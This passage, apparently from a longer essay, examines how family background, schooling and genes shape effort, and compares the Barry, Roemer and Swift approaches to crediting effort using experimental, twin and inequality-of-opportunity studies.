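Children who find it hard to wait for a reward may also find it hard to study for an exam months away. In *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, Alan and Ertac (2017) tested whether a school course could make children more patient. The study covered 37 state primary schools in Istanbul, and most of the pupils came from poorer families. Teachers in 25 randomly selected schools taught the course for at least two hours a week over eight weeks, and the other 12 schools were the comparison group. In one lesson, a girl called Zeynep wants a bike and uses a time machine to see her future with and without saving for it.

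After some children in Turkey took a course in patience, researchers offered pupils two small gifts immediately or a larger number a week later. According to *Teaching Patience in Classrooms for Improved Student Decision-Making and Behavior in Turkey*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, children who had not taken the course wanted 3.02 gifts on average before they would wait. Children who had taken it wanted 0.83 fewer. A year after the first course, 23 percent of the comparison pupils received a low behaviour grade, and the rate was 10 percentage points lower among pupils who had taken the course.

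Alan and Ertac followed up with 63 percent of the children almost three years later. The course still had an effect, but J-PAL reports that it lasted only among girls, pupils with good marks and those whose choices had been consistent from the start. So two children could take the same course and differ in how much patience they retained, partly because of how well they were already doing at school.

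Alan, Boneva and Ertac (2019), in *Ever Failed, Try Again, Succeed Better*, studied behaviour closer to studying than choosing more toys next week. They tested a course on grit, meaning persistence after setbacks, by giving pupils in two separate samples of primary schools a task that required real effort and offered real rewards. Pupils who had taken the course were more likely to put effort into getting better at the task, and more likely to succeed. Two and a half years later, they scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in a standardised maths test, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th centile to about the 58th.

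Other attempts to teach patience have had mixed results. In *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?*, Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2022) pooled earlier experiments and found an average effect that was "positive but uncertain". The students' age accounted for much of the difference between studies. They then tested a course in an experiment with young people and adults in Uganda. After 15 months, the course had a large effect on the young people's patience but none on the adults'. In the 2023 version of the paper, they report the same age pattern across the earlier experiments.

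The age pattern gives some support to Roemer's proposal to count everything before an age of consent as circumstance, because teaching seems to make the most difference in childhood. But if adults' patience is hard to change, a 40-year-old who never learned to wait is still acting on what happened before he was 16. A rule that holds him responsible for everything after 16 would therefore hold him responsible for effects of his childhood.

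### What happens at home

The courses in Istanbul did not change the children's families. An experiment in Germany came closer to changing what a child gets at home, by providing time with another adult. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with low incomes, little education or only one parent at home. They offered the child in 212 randomly selected families, usually aged between seven and nine, a volunteer mentor for a year. Mentors and children spent about 92 hours together on average.

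The researchers measured prosociality, which combines altruism, trust and consideration for others. Children offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who weren't, and the difference was still there two years after the programme ended. Better-off children in the same cities had scored 0.23 standard deviations above poorer children without mentors, so the programme was enough to close the gap. A child can be prosocial without trying hard, so this is only indirect evidence about effort. But it shows that a fairly small amount of adult attention can change a child's character, and some children get less of it than others. In the researchers' survey, children of single parents spent 46 percent more time alone at home than children living with two parents.

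Evidence on study effort is often observational. For example, *Parental environment and student achievement* (2025) uses test scores and questionnaires from more than 320,000 pupils in the Madrid region, and treats some of the answers as proxies for how much parents invest in their children and how much effort the children make. It finds that from a certain age, the returns to effort increase in every subject. If that is right, anything at home that makes it harder to study will lower older pupils' marks more than younger pupils'.

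The Madrid data are repeated cross-sections, so they describe the pupils at each date but don't follow the same children over time. Suppose they showed that children whose parents invest more also study more. The parents' help could be the cause, but parents might also help more when they see a child working hard, as the circus parents did. Or parents and children might both be conscientious because they share genes.

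### Inherited differences

Researchers use twin studies to try to separate the effects of genes from those of the home. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes probably explain the extra similarity.

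In the simplest version of the calculation, researchers double the difference between the two correlations. Suppose conscientiousness scores have a correlation of 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Genetic differences would then account for 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 40 percent, of the variation in scores. The shared home would account for 5 percent, which is the identical twins' correlation minus the genetic share (0.45 − 0.40), and everything else would account for the remaining 55 percent.

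Those numbers are invented, but twin studies of conscientiousness and self-control generally attribute a substantial share to genes and a small share to the shared home. The small share need not contradict the experiments on grit and mentoring. A twin study describes only the range of homes its twins have, and very poor families often don't take part. It cannot predict what would happen if children received something most of them lack, such as a course on persistence. The shared-home figure also covers only influences that make siblings more alike. If a divorce makes one twin more diligent and the other less so, its effect counts under "everything else".

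The estimated genetic share may also be too high. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the calculation counts the effect of that treatment as genetic. Genes can also affect effort through how other people respond to a child. A child who finds it easy to sit still may get more praise and teaching, and work harder as a result.

The remaining 55 percent includes illness, different friends and errors in the questionnaire, so even a society that counted both genes and upbringing as circumstances could not treat it as effort people are responsible for.

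### Differences among people from the same background

Background can affect effort and still leave most of the variation in effort unexplained. In the German study, the gap of 0.23 standard deviations between better-off and poorer children is small compared with the differences inside each group. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen poorer child would score higher than a randomly chosen better-off child about 44 times in 100. If the groups are also the same size, the division into richer and poorer would account for only about 1 percent of the variation in scores. A more detailed description of the children's circumstances would probably account for more, since Kosse and colleagues put a child in the poorer group for meeting any one of three criteria.

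People who share a disadvantage also differ in ways that affect how well they do. The Madrid study cites research by Edwards and colleagues on students who were the first in their families to go to university. Among these students, traits such as conscientiousness and extraversion predicted academic performance almost as well as admissions test scores did.

Disadvantage doesn't always lower people's aspirations. In the Italian schools without the programme, immigrant girls perceived more barriers, such as prejudice or lack of money, than immigrant boys did, yet they had higher aspirations. About 82 percent of them chose an academic or technical school, roughly the same share as Italian girls with equal scores. The programme reduced perceived barriers by about 0.4 standard deviations for both sexes, but it did not significantly change the girls' choices. An analyst who adjusted for the barriers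 on the assumption that they held everyone back would therefore have overcorrected for the girls, on average.

Diamond (2022), in *A Comment on "Goals and Gaps"*, points out that immigrants' children in the United States and Europe do as well as or better than other children whose parents have the same income. Extra effort is one possible explanation. Another is that income understates what some immigrant parents can offer. An engineer who drives a taxi because employers don't recognise her degree can still help with maths homework. Diamond compares how well the children do, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

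Disadvantage can also make a group look more hard-working by changing who is in it. In the French stores, minority cashiers working for unbiased managers served about 9 percent more customers than their colleagues. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain may have set a higher standard when hiring minority cashiers, because biased managers had lowered minority workers' performance in the past. If so, the minority cashiers were unusually good because weaker applicants had been screened out, not because discrimination made anyone work harder. A system that compared minority cashiers only with each other would then give an able cashier an ordinary rank, because the others had met the same higher standard.

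### What an average effect can support

An average effect above zero means that at least one person would have acted differently in other circumstances. This supports a general criticism of any system that treats effort as merit, because some people will lose credit for something their circumstances caused. The average does not identify those people and gives only a lower limit on how many there are.

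Out of every 100 immigrant boys, 67 would choose a demanding school without the Italian counselling programme and 76 would with it. The simplest explanation is that the programme changed the minds of nine boys and put nobody off. But perhaps some boys decided during counselling that they would rather learn a trade. The table shows both possibilities.

| Boys out of 100 | If the programme put nobody off | If it put five boys off |
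|---|---|---|
| Choose a demanding school either way | 67 | 62 |
| Choose one only with the programme | 9 | 14 |
| Choose one only without the programme | 0 | 5 |
| Choose a vocational school either way | 24 | 19 |

Both columns match the experiment's results. Suppose a scholarship board saw only the 33 boys who chose vocational schools without the programme, and marked all of them down for lack of ambition. At least nine of them, and possibly 14 or more, would have chosen differently with some encouragement. The others may have preferred vocational school all along, and the board couldn't tell the two groups apart from its records.

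An average effect of zero doesn't show that the system is fair, either. The programme had no significant effect on immigrant girls overall, but Carlana and colleagues used machine learning to look for differences within the sample and found that girls with less educated mothers and middling test scores seemed to benefit. A board that relied on the average for girls would have missed this. Predictions for narrower groups are more informative, but each is still an average over the girls in that group.

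A supermarket might try to be fair by crediting every minority cashier with the average effect of her manager's bias, which is 0.28 items a minute for each standard deviation of bias. This would correct the group's average, but it would give too little credit to the cashiers whom the bias slows most and too much to those it doesn't slow at all.

The supermarket could instead try to measure the effect on each cashier, since it observes her under several managers. This is easier than in Dev's case, because Dev's background never changes, but a cashier's speed still varies too much from day to day. Scanning speed has a standard deviation of 2.9 items a minute across the whole sample. Some of that comes from differences between cashiers and stores, so suppose the standard deviation of one cashier's daily speed is only 2. If she works ten days under a more biased manager and ten under a less biased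 one, chance alone will typically shift the difference between her two averages by about 0.9 items a minute, three times the effect the store is trying to measure. Reducing that error to half the size of the effect would take about 400 days under each manager, but a cashier on one of these six-month contracts works only about 110 days in total.

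## Who should answer for effort that background has shaped?

Even if the supermarket knew exactly how much each manager's bias slowed each cashier, it would still have to decide whether to pay a cashier for the items she scanned or for the items she would have scanned under an unbiased manager. People who agree on every fact in the till records can still disagree about that choice.

Economists who study opportunity have three standard answers, named after John Roemer and two British political philosophers, Brian Barry and Adam Swift. Barry would respect the effort people make, whatever caused it. Roemer would first remove the part of that effort that circumstances explain. Swift would let people keep advantages that come from their parents' efforts in raising them. Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy (2010), in *Effort or Circumstances*, wrote each answer as a regression and applied all three to French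 health data.

### Barry, Roemer and Swift

Roemer and Barry disagreed about how to treat effort that comes from parental pressure. Roemer wrote that Asian children generally work hard at school because their parents press them to, and that the children do not control this pressure. He would therefore not reward the extra work it produces. According to Roemer, Barry replied that the pressure makes the children's work no less admirable or deserving. The example relies on a generalisation about a large group, but the same question arises for any child with demanding parents.

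Barry's view has a good deal in its favour. The child with demanding parents gave up her evenings, whether or not the idea was hers. Andre lists two further arguments for rewarding actual choices. People may behave worse if they are not fully accountable for what they do, and it seems odd to pay a lazy worker for hard work he didn't do but would have done in another situation. The view also suits anyone who thinks people should answer for their preferences, wherever those came from. Jusot and colleagues suggest that Barry sides with Dworkin here, and Roemer with Arneson and Cohen, who hold people responsible only for what they control. The disagreement is the same as the one about the man who likes plovers' eggs, but it concerns hard work rather than an expensive taste.

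Barry's view is harder to accept when the question is blame. Barry would hold two smokers equally responsible even if one is the son of smokers and the other the son of non-smokers. Roemer would hold the smokers' son less responsible, because he counts the part of smoking that comes from family background as a circumstance.

Roemer's best argument is consistency. If nobody should do worse in life because of who their parents are, it is hard to see why parents' influence should be unfair when it works through money but fair when it works through habits. A child may do badly in an exam because her parents could not pay for a tutor or because nobody at home thought exams worth the trouble, and she chose neither. The argument is especially strong for inherited traits, such as a genetic susceptibility to addiction.

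A system that ranks people cannot favor everyone, which makes it hard to combine Barry's view of the hard-working child with Roemer's view of the smokers' son. Many people will be drawn to that combination because it gives credit in one case and withholds blame in the other. But if the system makes allowance for Dev's shorter hours because of his background, Dev moves up relative to Alan, and Alan's extra hours count for less.

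Swift starts with the parents, arguing that much inequality passes from one generation to the next through intimate family life, which people have good reason to value. If a mother reads to her daughter every night and the daughter grows up to enjoy studying, a state that wanted to remove this advantage would have to stop the reading or cancel out its effects. He argues that preventing such inequality would violate the family's autonomy in a way that limits on gifts of money or inheritance would not. Jusot and colleagues connect Swift's argument to Rawls, who gave basic liberties, including freedom of association, priority over equality of opportunity.

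It is difficult to be fair to both parents and children. If society respects what the mother did, her daughter keeps an advantage she didn't earn. If society fully compensates the child next door, whose parents never read to him, the mother's efforts give her daughter no advantage over him. Jusot and colleagues mention a milder version of Swift's view that protects only what better-than-average parents pass on. Children with bad parents would still be compensated, but not at the expense of children with good parents. That could work for a government that can hire more teachers, but it doesn't help the college with one tutor, because any tutoring it gives Dev is withheld from Alan.

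In practice, Roemer is closer to Swift than his measure suggests. Roemer considers whether to tax upper-middle-class parents for reading to their children, and says no society today would support this. He would instead hire more teaching staff, so that every young child has an adult to read to them. Swift could accept that too. They disagree when the children have grown up, some study more than others, and an institution has to decide whose effort counts for more.

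### Three regressions with the same predictions

In the notation used earlier, y is the outcome, c is circumstance and e is recorded effort. Leaving out constants, the three views are:

- Barry: y = αc + βe + u
- Roemer: first e = δc + ê, then y = αc + βê + u
- Swift: first c = τe + ĉ, then y = αĉ + βe + u

Here u is whatever the equation leaves unexplained, and the analyst estimates α and β separately for each view. Barry's version uses effort as recorded. Roemer's replaces it with ê, the part of effort that circumstances do not predict. Swift's keeps effort as recorded but replaces circumstance with ĉ, the part of circumstance that effort does not predict.

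The six students show how much this can matter. Suppose each hour of weekly study adds one mark, an advantaged home adds 10 marks directly because a parent can explain difficult material, and luck plays no part. Ada, Alan and Amy, who study 20, 30 and 40 hours, get 30, 40 and 50 marks. Dan, Dora and Dev, who study 5, 15 and 25 hours, get 5, 15 and 25. If "home" is 1 for an advantaged student and 0 for a disadvantaged one, the three regressions give:

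- Barry: mark = 10 × home + 1 × hours
- Roemer: mark = 15 + 25 × home + 1 × (hours that home does not predict)
- Swift: mark = −1.9 + 10 × (home that hours do not predict) + 1.3 × hours

In Roemer's version, the effect of home rises from 10 marks to 25 because it includes the marks from the 15 extra hours that advantaged students study. In Swift's version, each hour of study is worth 1.3 marks instead of 1, because students who study more usually come from advantaged homes and his version counts that overlap as effort.

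| | Barry | Roemer | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks credited to Alan's effort, compared with the average student | +7.5 | 0 | +9.8 |
| Marks credited to Dev's effort, compared with the average student | +2.5 | +10 | +3.3 |
| Share of the variation in marks credited to effort | 72% | 30% | 94% |
| Share credited to circumstance | 28% | 70% | 6% |

All three equations reproduce every student's mark exactly, apart from rounding, so how well they fit gives no reason to prefer one over another. Yet effort accounts for between 30 and 94 percent of the variation, depending on the equation. If the tutor goes to whoever contributed more, Alan gets the tutor under Barry's and Swift's versions, and Dev does under Roemer's.

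This differs from the earlier problem of not knowing how many hours an advantaged home adds. Suppose an experiment proved that it adds exactly 15 hours for every student. Barry could accept the result and still give the place to Alan, because Alan did study for 30 hours.

The regressions are only rough translations of the philosophy. To calculate the shares in Barry's version, Jusot and colleagues use a standard method that divides the overlap between effort and circumstance equally, which nothing in Barry's argument requires. Swift's version is rougher still. He wanted to protect bedtime reading, not everything money can buy, but the regression counts any advantage that goes along with long hours as effort, including a quiet room that only richer parents can afford. Jusot and colleagues say that a strict reading would protect only the effort parents put into bringing up their children, but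 few surveys describe that effort fully, so they treat their version as a kind of upper bound.

### How much the choice matters for health in France

The French data come from a 2006 national survey. Jusot and colleagues used answers from 6,074 adults, who rated their own health and described their childhoods. The circumstances included the parents' education, occupations, health, smoking and drinking, and the family's finances when the respondent was 12. The researchers measured effort by whether respondents didn't smoke, weren't obese, and ate vegetables every day. They put age and sex in a separate category.

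| View | Circumstances | Effort | Age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | 45.7% | 6.7% | 47.6% |
| Roemer | 46.4% | 6.1% | 47.4% |
| Swift | 44.5% | 8.1% | 47.3% |

The circumstance share changes by less than 2 percentage points. Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy (2013) concluded in the later journal version, *Circumstances and Efforts*, that the choice of principle makes "little difference" in practice to how much of the explained inequality in health they attribute to circumstances and to effort.

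The three views differ only in how they treat the overlap between effort and circumstance, and in these data the overlap was small. Childhood circumstances predicted the habits weakly. People whose mothers were farmers were about 8 percentage points more likely to be non-smokers than people whose mothers had elementary jobs, but predictions of the three habits scored between 0.03 and 0.07 on a measure of fit where 0 means that circumstances add nothing. Among the six students, by contrast, home background accounts for 46 percent of the variation in study hours. The habits also explained little of the variation in health, so there was little effort-related variation to reassign.

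Neither condition necessarily holds elsewhere. Study hours may depend on home background much more than eating vegetables does. A survey with finer measures might also give effort a larger role, since three yes-or-no questions can't distinguish someone who quit smoking last month from someone who never started.

The result also depends on modelling choices. When Jusot and colleagues set the effects of all statistically insignificant circumstances to zero, the circumstance share was 44.6 percent in Roemer's version and 38.9 percent in Swift's, which tripled the gap to almost 6 points. Effort's share was 6.5 percent in Roemer's version and 11.5 percent in Swift's. All these figures are shares of only the health inequality that the regressions explain, and much of the variation between people remains unexplained.

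A small change in national shares can also hide larger changes for individuals. Suppose 35 percent of smokers' children smoke, and 20 percent of other people's children do. Under Roemer's approach, a smoker's excess over what his background predicts is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65, if his parents smoked, and 1 − 0.20, or 0.80, if they didn't. Barry would give both men a 1. A hospital that turned these numbers into responsibility weights could treat the two men differently under Roemer's approach but the same under Barry's, even if parental smoking explained very little of the country's health inequality.

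### If every effort has a cause

Roemer's method removes the part of Dev's effort that his listed circumstances explain. The remaining 10 hours above the average for his type presumably have causes too. He may have been born with a patient temperament, or had a teacher who took an interest in him. Rawls held that even the willingness to make an effort depends on fortunate family and social circumstances. If the analyst lists each cause once it is discovered, the remainder keeps shrinking, and with a complete list ê would be zero for everyone.

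Cohen was prepared to follow the argument about free will that far, but Roemer is not. As a compatibilist, Roemer believes people can be responsible for their actions even if every thought and action corresponds to a physical state of the brain. He generally holds people responsible for what they do after calm, conscious thought, though he accepts that science may one day explain those actions by circumstances for which nobody was responsible.

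Roemer considers the sceptical argument that belief in responsibility is false but might have spread because it helped humans shun dangerous people. He thinks evolution may well have given us the belief, which he calls "part of who we are", but he doesn't conclude that it is false. His account explains why people go on holding each other responsible. It does less to show that they are right to do so, since a sceptic could call any useful illusion part of who we are.

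His compatibilism is also why he objects to counting brain scans as circumstances. In the regression, a scan detailed enough to predict each student's hours perfectly would reduce every student's ê to zero, even for hours they chose responsibly. He would excuse someone on the basis of a scan only if a causal theory explained how the action came about.

For Roemer, the line between circumstance and responsibility depends on what researchers currently understand. He expects society to hold people responsible for fewer actions as social science matures. An automated system built on his view would need revising each time researchers showed how another circumstance affects behaviour. Two people who behaved identically could get different estimates because one applied before a revision and the other after it.

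Roemer's account of responsibility is in tension with his measure of effort. Suppose Jill, the woman from a disadvantaged background in his example, thought calmly about her options and decided to study less because she needed the wages from an evening job. By the test of calm, conscious thought, she is responsible for that decision. The centile rule nevertheless excuses her for whatever part of it is typical of people with her background. Compatibilism alone therefore gives no reason to prefer Roemer's view to Barry's, and Barry's seems to fit it more naturally. To reach the centile rule, Roemer also needs the premise that it is fair to compare people only with others who faced the same difficulties. That premise is reasonable, but people can reject it whatever they think about free will.

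### The age of consent

The standard of calm, conscious thought applies to adults. Children are still forming their characters, which is why Roemer wants an age of moral consent. He would accept responsibility growing gradually until about 18, but for simplicity he uses a single cut-off in adolescence, such as 16. Adults can still praise and scold younger children, because this is how children learn what responsibility is. But he says that, strictly speaking, children below the cut-off do not exert effort in the sense of responsible choice.

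For anyone who accepts the cut-off, Barry and Roemer's dispute about the schoolchild with demanding parents applies only once she turns 16. If she is 12, all her work counts as circumstance, and so does a classmate's idleness.

The cut-off also affects how Roemer treats adults. Since childhood counts as circumstance, a man who already smoked at 16 belongs in a type with others who did. The rule then discounts whatever later smoking is typical of men who started that young. If Ben had his first cigarette a month before turning 16 and a friend had his a month after turning 16, only Ben would belong to that type. Any sharp cut-off creates cases like this. Phasing in responsibility gradually would reduce the difference in treatment, but someone would have to decide how responsible a 14-year-old is compared with a 15-year-old.

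One might object that this leaves adults responsible for very little, since what people have achieved by 16 may severely limit what they can earn at 30. Roemer accepts the premise but does not think it is a reason to lower the age. He would start compensating much earlier, through state-funded early education and paid parental leave, so that nearly all children have good skills and a good character by 16. If large differences remained, he would compensate the disadvantaged as adults, and he admits that this has "quite radical" implications for redistribution.

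In *Inequality of Income Acquisition* (2015), Hufe, Peichl, Roemer and a fourth co-author estimated how the cut-off affects measured inequality of opportunity. They report that studies of rich democracies usually attribute only about 20 percent of income inequality to circumstances, partly because surveys record so few of them. They used one American and one British data set that include people's childhood accomplishments as well as their adult incomes, so childhood test scores in reading and maths, for example, could count as circumstances.

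In the 2015 draft, Hufe and colleagues put the circumstance share at over 45 percent in the United States and over 31 percent in the United Kingdom. Their revised estimates are a little lower. Adding childhood circumstances to the usual list raises the share from 27 to 43 percent in the United States and from 18 to 27 percent in the United Kingdom.

So counting childhood as circumstance raised the circumstance share by 16 points in one country and 9 in the other. In the main French results, the gap between Roemer's and Swift's views was 2 points. The comparison is loose because the outcomes and methods differ. Part of the rise also doesn't depend on the age of consent, because the childhood records include things such as the time parents spent with a child, which hardly anyone would call the child's choice. The age of consent matters most for the test scores. A 12-year-old's reading score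 partly reflects how much she has read, and a critic who holds children partly responsible for that would count only part of the score as circumstance.

### What people reward when they know the cause

Roemer wants planners to adopt their society's views of responsibility rather than impose their own theory, which is why he called his original proposal "pragmatic". That makes it important to know what those views are. Andre's *Shallow Meritocracy* examines them in detail through a series of experiments with about 9,000 people in the United States.

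The main experiment used the workers to whom a lottery had assigned a rate of 50 cents or 10 cents a task. They searched the web for email addresses, which takes time but no special skill. Workers who knew they would get the high rate completed 16.8 tasks on average, compared with 5.0 for those who knew they would get the low rate. Andre then asked 653 members of the public to act as spectators. Each judged eight cases, seven hypothetical and one real, without knowing which was real. In each case, the spectator saw a pair of workers, one on each rate, and could divide their combined earnings however seemed fair. Andre carried out the real decisions of 100 spectators.

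For half of the spectators, the workers had learned their rate only after they finished, so both had worked with the same expectations. For the other half, the workers had known their rate from the start, so one had a strong reason to work and the other a weak one. Both groups saw the same numbers of tasks in the seven hypothetical cases. If each worker completed 25 tasks and neither knew his rate, they look equally willing to work. If both knew, the one who worked for 10 cents a task looks much more willing, and someone who shared Roemer's view would give him more.

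Spectators compensated the low-paid worker for his unlucky pay rate, but gave him nothing extra for its effect on how hard he worked. Without any redistribution, he would have received 31.9 percent of the money on average. Spectators gave him 44.1 percent when the workers had not known their rates and 43.6 percent when they had. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a 1-point increase. When Andre pooled this experiment with two variants, covering 2,409 people, the effect was 0.0 points, with a margin of 0.7 either way.

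Spectators knew how much pay affects effort, so underestimating the effect doesn't explain their decisions. When Andre offered them a reward for guessing accurately, they estimated that workers would do 3.46 times as many tasks at the high rate as at the low rate, and the true figure was 3.33. Forgetting the effect doesn't explain their decisions either. Another group read about it just before deciding, along with comments from workers who said the low rate wasn't worth their time, and still gave the low-paid worker 43.5 percent.

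People's decisions did change when they knew what the particular worker would have done. In a further experiment with 945 spectators, Andre had new workers commit in advance to a number of tasks at each rate. The lottery then picked a rate, and they had to complete the number they had promised for it. Their commitments revealed their counterfactual effort, which normally can't be observed. In the cases Andre compared, the low-paid worker had always done less than his partner. Spectators who learned that he would have matched his partner at the high rate gave him 9.7 points more than spectators who learned that he would have done no more at that rate. Those who learned nothing about his counterfactual effort treated him much as if higher pay would not have changed it. Andre calls this a "burden of the doubt".

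The average concealed a sharp disagreement. From decisions in which spectators knew the counterfactual, Andre estimated how many people hold each of four views:

| View | What the low-paid worker deserves | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choice | A share equal to his share of the tasks done | 40% |
| Comparable choice | A share based on what he would have done at the high rate | 28% |
| Libertarian | Whatever he earned at his own rate | 16% |
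| Egalitarian | Half | 15% |

The first view is close to Barry's and the second to Roemer's. Swift's view has no counterpart because the workers' parents had nothing to do with the lottery. In a separate study that asked people to explain their reasoning, one defender of actual choice wrote, "I went with what was. Not what could've been."

The 40 percent and 28 percent shares come from 630 people and one kind of task, and Andre found that they change with the setting, so they are not fixed features of American opinion. More people rewarded comparable choice when the unequal rates had come about unfairly, for instance because one worker had selfishly taken the high rate. More also did so when they were handing out an extra $20 bonus instead of dividing money the workers had already earned.

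Hypothetical cases closer to ordinary life gave similar results. In one, a white employee works hard for a promotion and wins a $10,000 bonus, while a Black colleague does not try, because their racist boss has never promoted anyone who isn't white. Only 42 percent of respondents gave the Black employee any of the bonus, and his average share was 14 percent. The proportion giving him something was 23 percentage points higher among respondents who learned that he would have worked just as hard in his colleague's position. In a separate survey, 81 percent called the two employees' unequal circumstances unfair, yet 96 percent thought it fair that their different choices led to unequal outcomes. In a case about two software developers, one of whom had inherited enough money to risk founding a company, learning what the other would have done made much less difference to respondents.

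In the main estimate, more Americans reward actual effort than comparable effort, but neither group is a majority. If Roemer's pragmatic planner deferred to Americans' views, the planner would have no clear mandate for the centile rule.

### Training a system on people's judgments

Training a model to predict human judgments about who deserves what may not let a developer avoid the philosophical question. If the training examples resembled those in Andre's main experiment, the model would in effect learn Barry's view, compensating people for a low pay rate but ignoring the effect of that rate on how hard they worked. Andre did not test this, and judgments about hospital treatment may differ from judgments about pay.

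The usual checks would not reveal a problem. Developers normally test such a model by comparing its predictions with human judgments left out of its training data. Those judgments would also ignore the causes of effort, so the model would score well.

The model would also misrepresent some of the people who trained it. When nobody knows what a worker would have done at the higher rate, a judge who thinks the answer is irrelevant and a judge who thinks it matters but has no proof both reward the tasks he completed. Their judgments are the same, so a model trained on them cannot identify the judges' principles either, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

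The developer could fix that by adding cases that state the counterfactual, as Andre did. The views would then imply different answers, and the developer would have to choose among them, a choice that averaging hides. In one of Andre's cases, the low-paid worker did 15 of the 50 tasks but would have done as many as his partner at the high rate. Spectators gave him 33 percent of the money on average, slightly more than his 30 percent share of the work, but they were divided. Of their decisions, 87 percent fell within five points of one of three figures: the 8 percent he had originally earned, 30 percent, or an equal split. A model trained to predict the average would give an answer close to Barry's, and that answer would not show that some people wanted to give the worker half.

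If the developer chose Roemer's view instead, they would need to know how hard each person would have worked in better circumstances. Andre could find this out because pay rates are easy to describe in advance and he could hold workers to what they promised for each one, but the college cannot ask Dev to commit to the hours he would have studied after a different childhood.

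## How much inequality do population studies credit to effort?

Most economists who study inequality of opportunity measure how much of a country's inequality is associated with circumstances such as parents' education, and usually credit the rest to effort. They don't try to estimate what a particular person would have done under different circumstances.

### Splitting inequality by type

Suppose a country has four workers. Rita's and Nilo's parents left school early, while Lia's and Hugo's parents finished school. The table shows the workers' yearly earnings in thousands.

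| Worker | Parents finished school | Earnings | Average for the type | Earnings with background equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rita | no | 10 | 25 | 14.1 |
| Nilo | no | 40 | 25 | 56.6 |
| Lia | yes | 20 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Hugo | yes | 80 | 50 | 56.6 |

A common measure of inequality in this field is the mean log deviation, which is the logarithm of average earnings minus the average logarithm of earnings. It is zero when everyone earns the same and rises as earnings spread out. For these four workers it is 0.282. If each worker earned the average for their type, it would be 0.059. The economist divides 0.059 by 0.282 and concludes that circumstances account for 21 percent of the inequality. The other 79 percent lies within types, between Rita and Nilo and between Lia and Hugo, and the economist attributes it to effort.

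The calculation doesn't measure effort. Nilo may earn four times as much as Rita because he works longer hours, because a cousin found him a good job, or because Rita made a mistake on the survey form. The calculation attributes the gap to effort in all three cases.

The percentage also depends on how the economist measures inequality. The Gini coefficient, a more familiar measure based on the gaps between every pair of earners, is 0.383 for actual earnings and 0.167 for type averages. By that measure, circumstances account for 43 percent of the inequality among the same four people.

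Comparing averages can miss some unfairness. Suppose half the people from poor homes and half the people from rich homes make a high effort. People from poor homes earn 30 with high effort and 10 with low effort, while people from rich homes earn 20 either way. Both groups average 20, so the circumstance share is zero, even though a poor person earns half as much as a rich person when both make a low effort. An economist could detect this by comparing people who made equal efforts, but would need data on effort.

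In *Is Inequality of Opportunity Robust to the Measurement Approach?*, Ramos and Van de gaer (2020) calculated both kinds of measure for most European countries and found that the choice between them substantially changed how the countries ranked. Their effort variables were education, occupation, work status and marital status, none of which measures how hard people tried.

### The Brazilian regression

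Sorting people into types becomes impractical with more than a few circumstances, because the groups get too small. Bourguignon, Ferreira and Menéndez (2007), in *Inequality of opportunity in Brazil*, used a regression instead. They studied the earnings of men in Brazilian cities in 1996 and had data on five circumstances: the father's education, the mother's education, the father's occupation, race, and region of birth. Their method, applied to the four workers, goes like this:

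1. Regress the logarithm of earnings on circumstances. With parents' schooling as the only circumstance, typical earnings are 20 for Rita and Nilo's type and 40 for Lia and Hugo's. (Typical here means the geometric mean, because the regression uses logarithms.)
2. Record how far each person is from what is typical for their circumstances. Rita and Lia earn half the typical amount, while Nilo and Hugo earn twice as much.
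3. Simulate earnings as if everyone had average circumstances. Typical earnings are then 28.3 for everyone. Rita and Lia would earn half of that and Nilo and Hugo twice as much, which gives the last column of the table.
4. Measure inequality in the simulated earnings and subtract it from actual inequality. The simulated figure is 0.223, so equalising background removes 0.059 of the original 0.282, or 21 percent.

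The regression gives the same answer as the type averages because the example has only one circumstance and earnings have the same relative spread in both types. With real data the two methods can give different answers, since the regression assumes a simple form for how circumstances combine.

The regression needs no data on effort. To see why, take the earlier equations for Barry's and Roemer's views, with log earnings as the outcome: log earnings = αc + βe + u, and e = δc + ê. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

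log earnings = (α + βδ)c + (βê + u)

The regression estimates a single number, α + βδ, which combines the direct effect of background on pay (α) with its effect through effort (βδ). If people with educated parents earn more partly because they work longer hours, the regression counts that part of their advantage as circumstance, which Roemer would want but Barry would not.

Bourguignon and colleagues found that the five circumstances accounted for between 10 and 37 percent of earnings inequality, depending on when the men were born and how much bias from unobserved factors the researchers allowed for. Parental education mattered most. They also tried to separate the direct effect of circumstances (α) from the effect that passes through effort (βδ), and estimated that 60 percent of the effect was direct. In a correction, Bourguignon and colleagues (2013) said this split was not reliable, though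 they still considered the method useful for estimating a lower bound on the total. The best-known regression in the field therefore does not establish how much of the effect of background passes through effort.

### Why economists call the share a lower bound

Suppose researchers learn that Rita and Lia grew up in the countryside and Nilo and Hugo in cities. If they sort the workers by birthplace as well as parents' schooling, each worker is in a type alone, and the circumstance share rises from 21 to 100 percent. Adding a circumstance can only divide existing types into smaller ones, which never reduces the inequality between types. If the new circumstance is unrelated to earnings, the share stays the same.

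No survey records every circumstance, so Ferreira and Gignoux (2011), in *The Measurement of Inequality of Opportunity*, treat the share of inequality they attribute to circumstances as a lower bound. They estimated this share at between a quarter and a half of consumption inequality in six Latin American countries. The measured share can rise considerably with better data, as it did when Hufe and colleagues added childhood circumstances to the usual list.

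A lower bound on the share of inequality due to circumstance is an upper bound on the share due to effort, so a newspaper that reports a circumstance share of 20 percent as "80 percent effort" gives effort the largest share the method allows. Comparisons between countries are also risky. *Lower Bounds on Inequality of Opportunity and Measurement Error* (Balcázar, 2015) used 27 household surveys and found that the error in lower bounds can be substantial and can vary considerably between countries. One country might look less fair than another only because its survey included more questions about childhood.

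### An upper bound from following the same people

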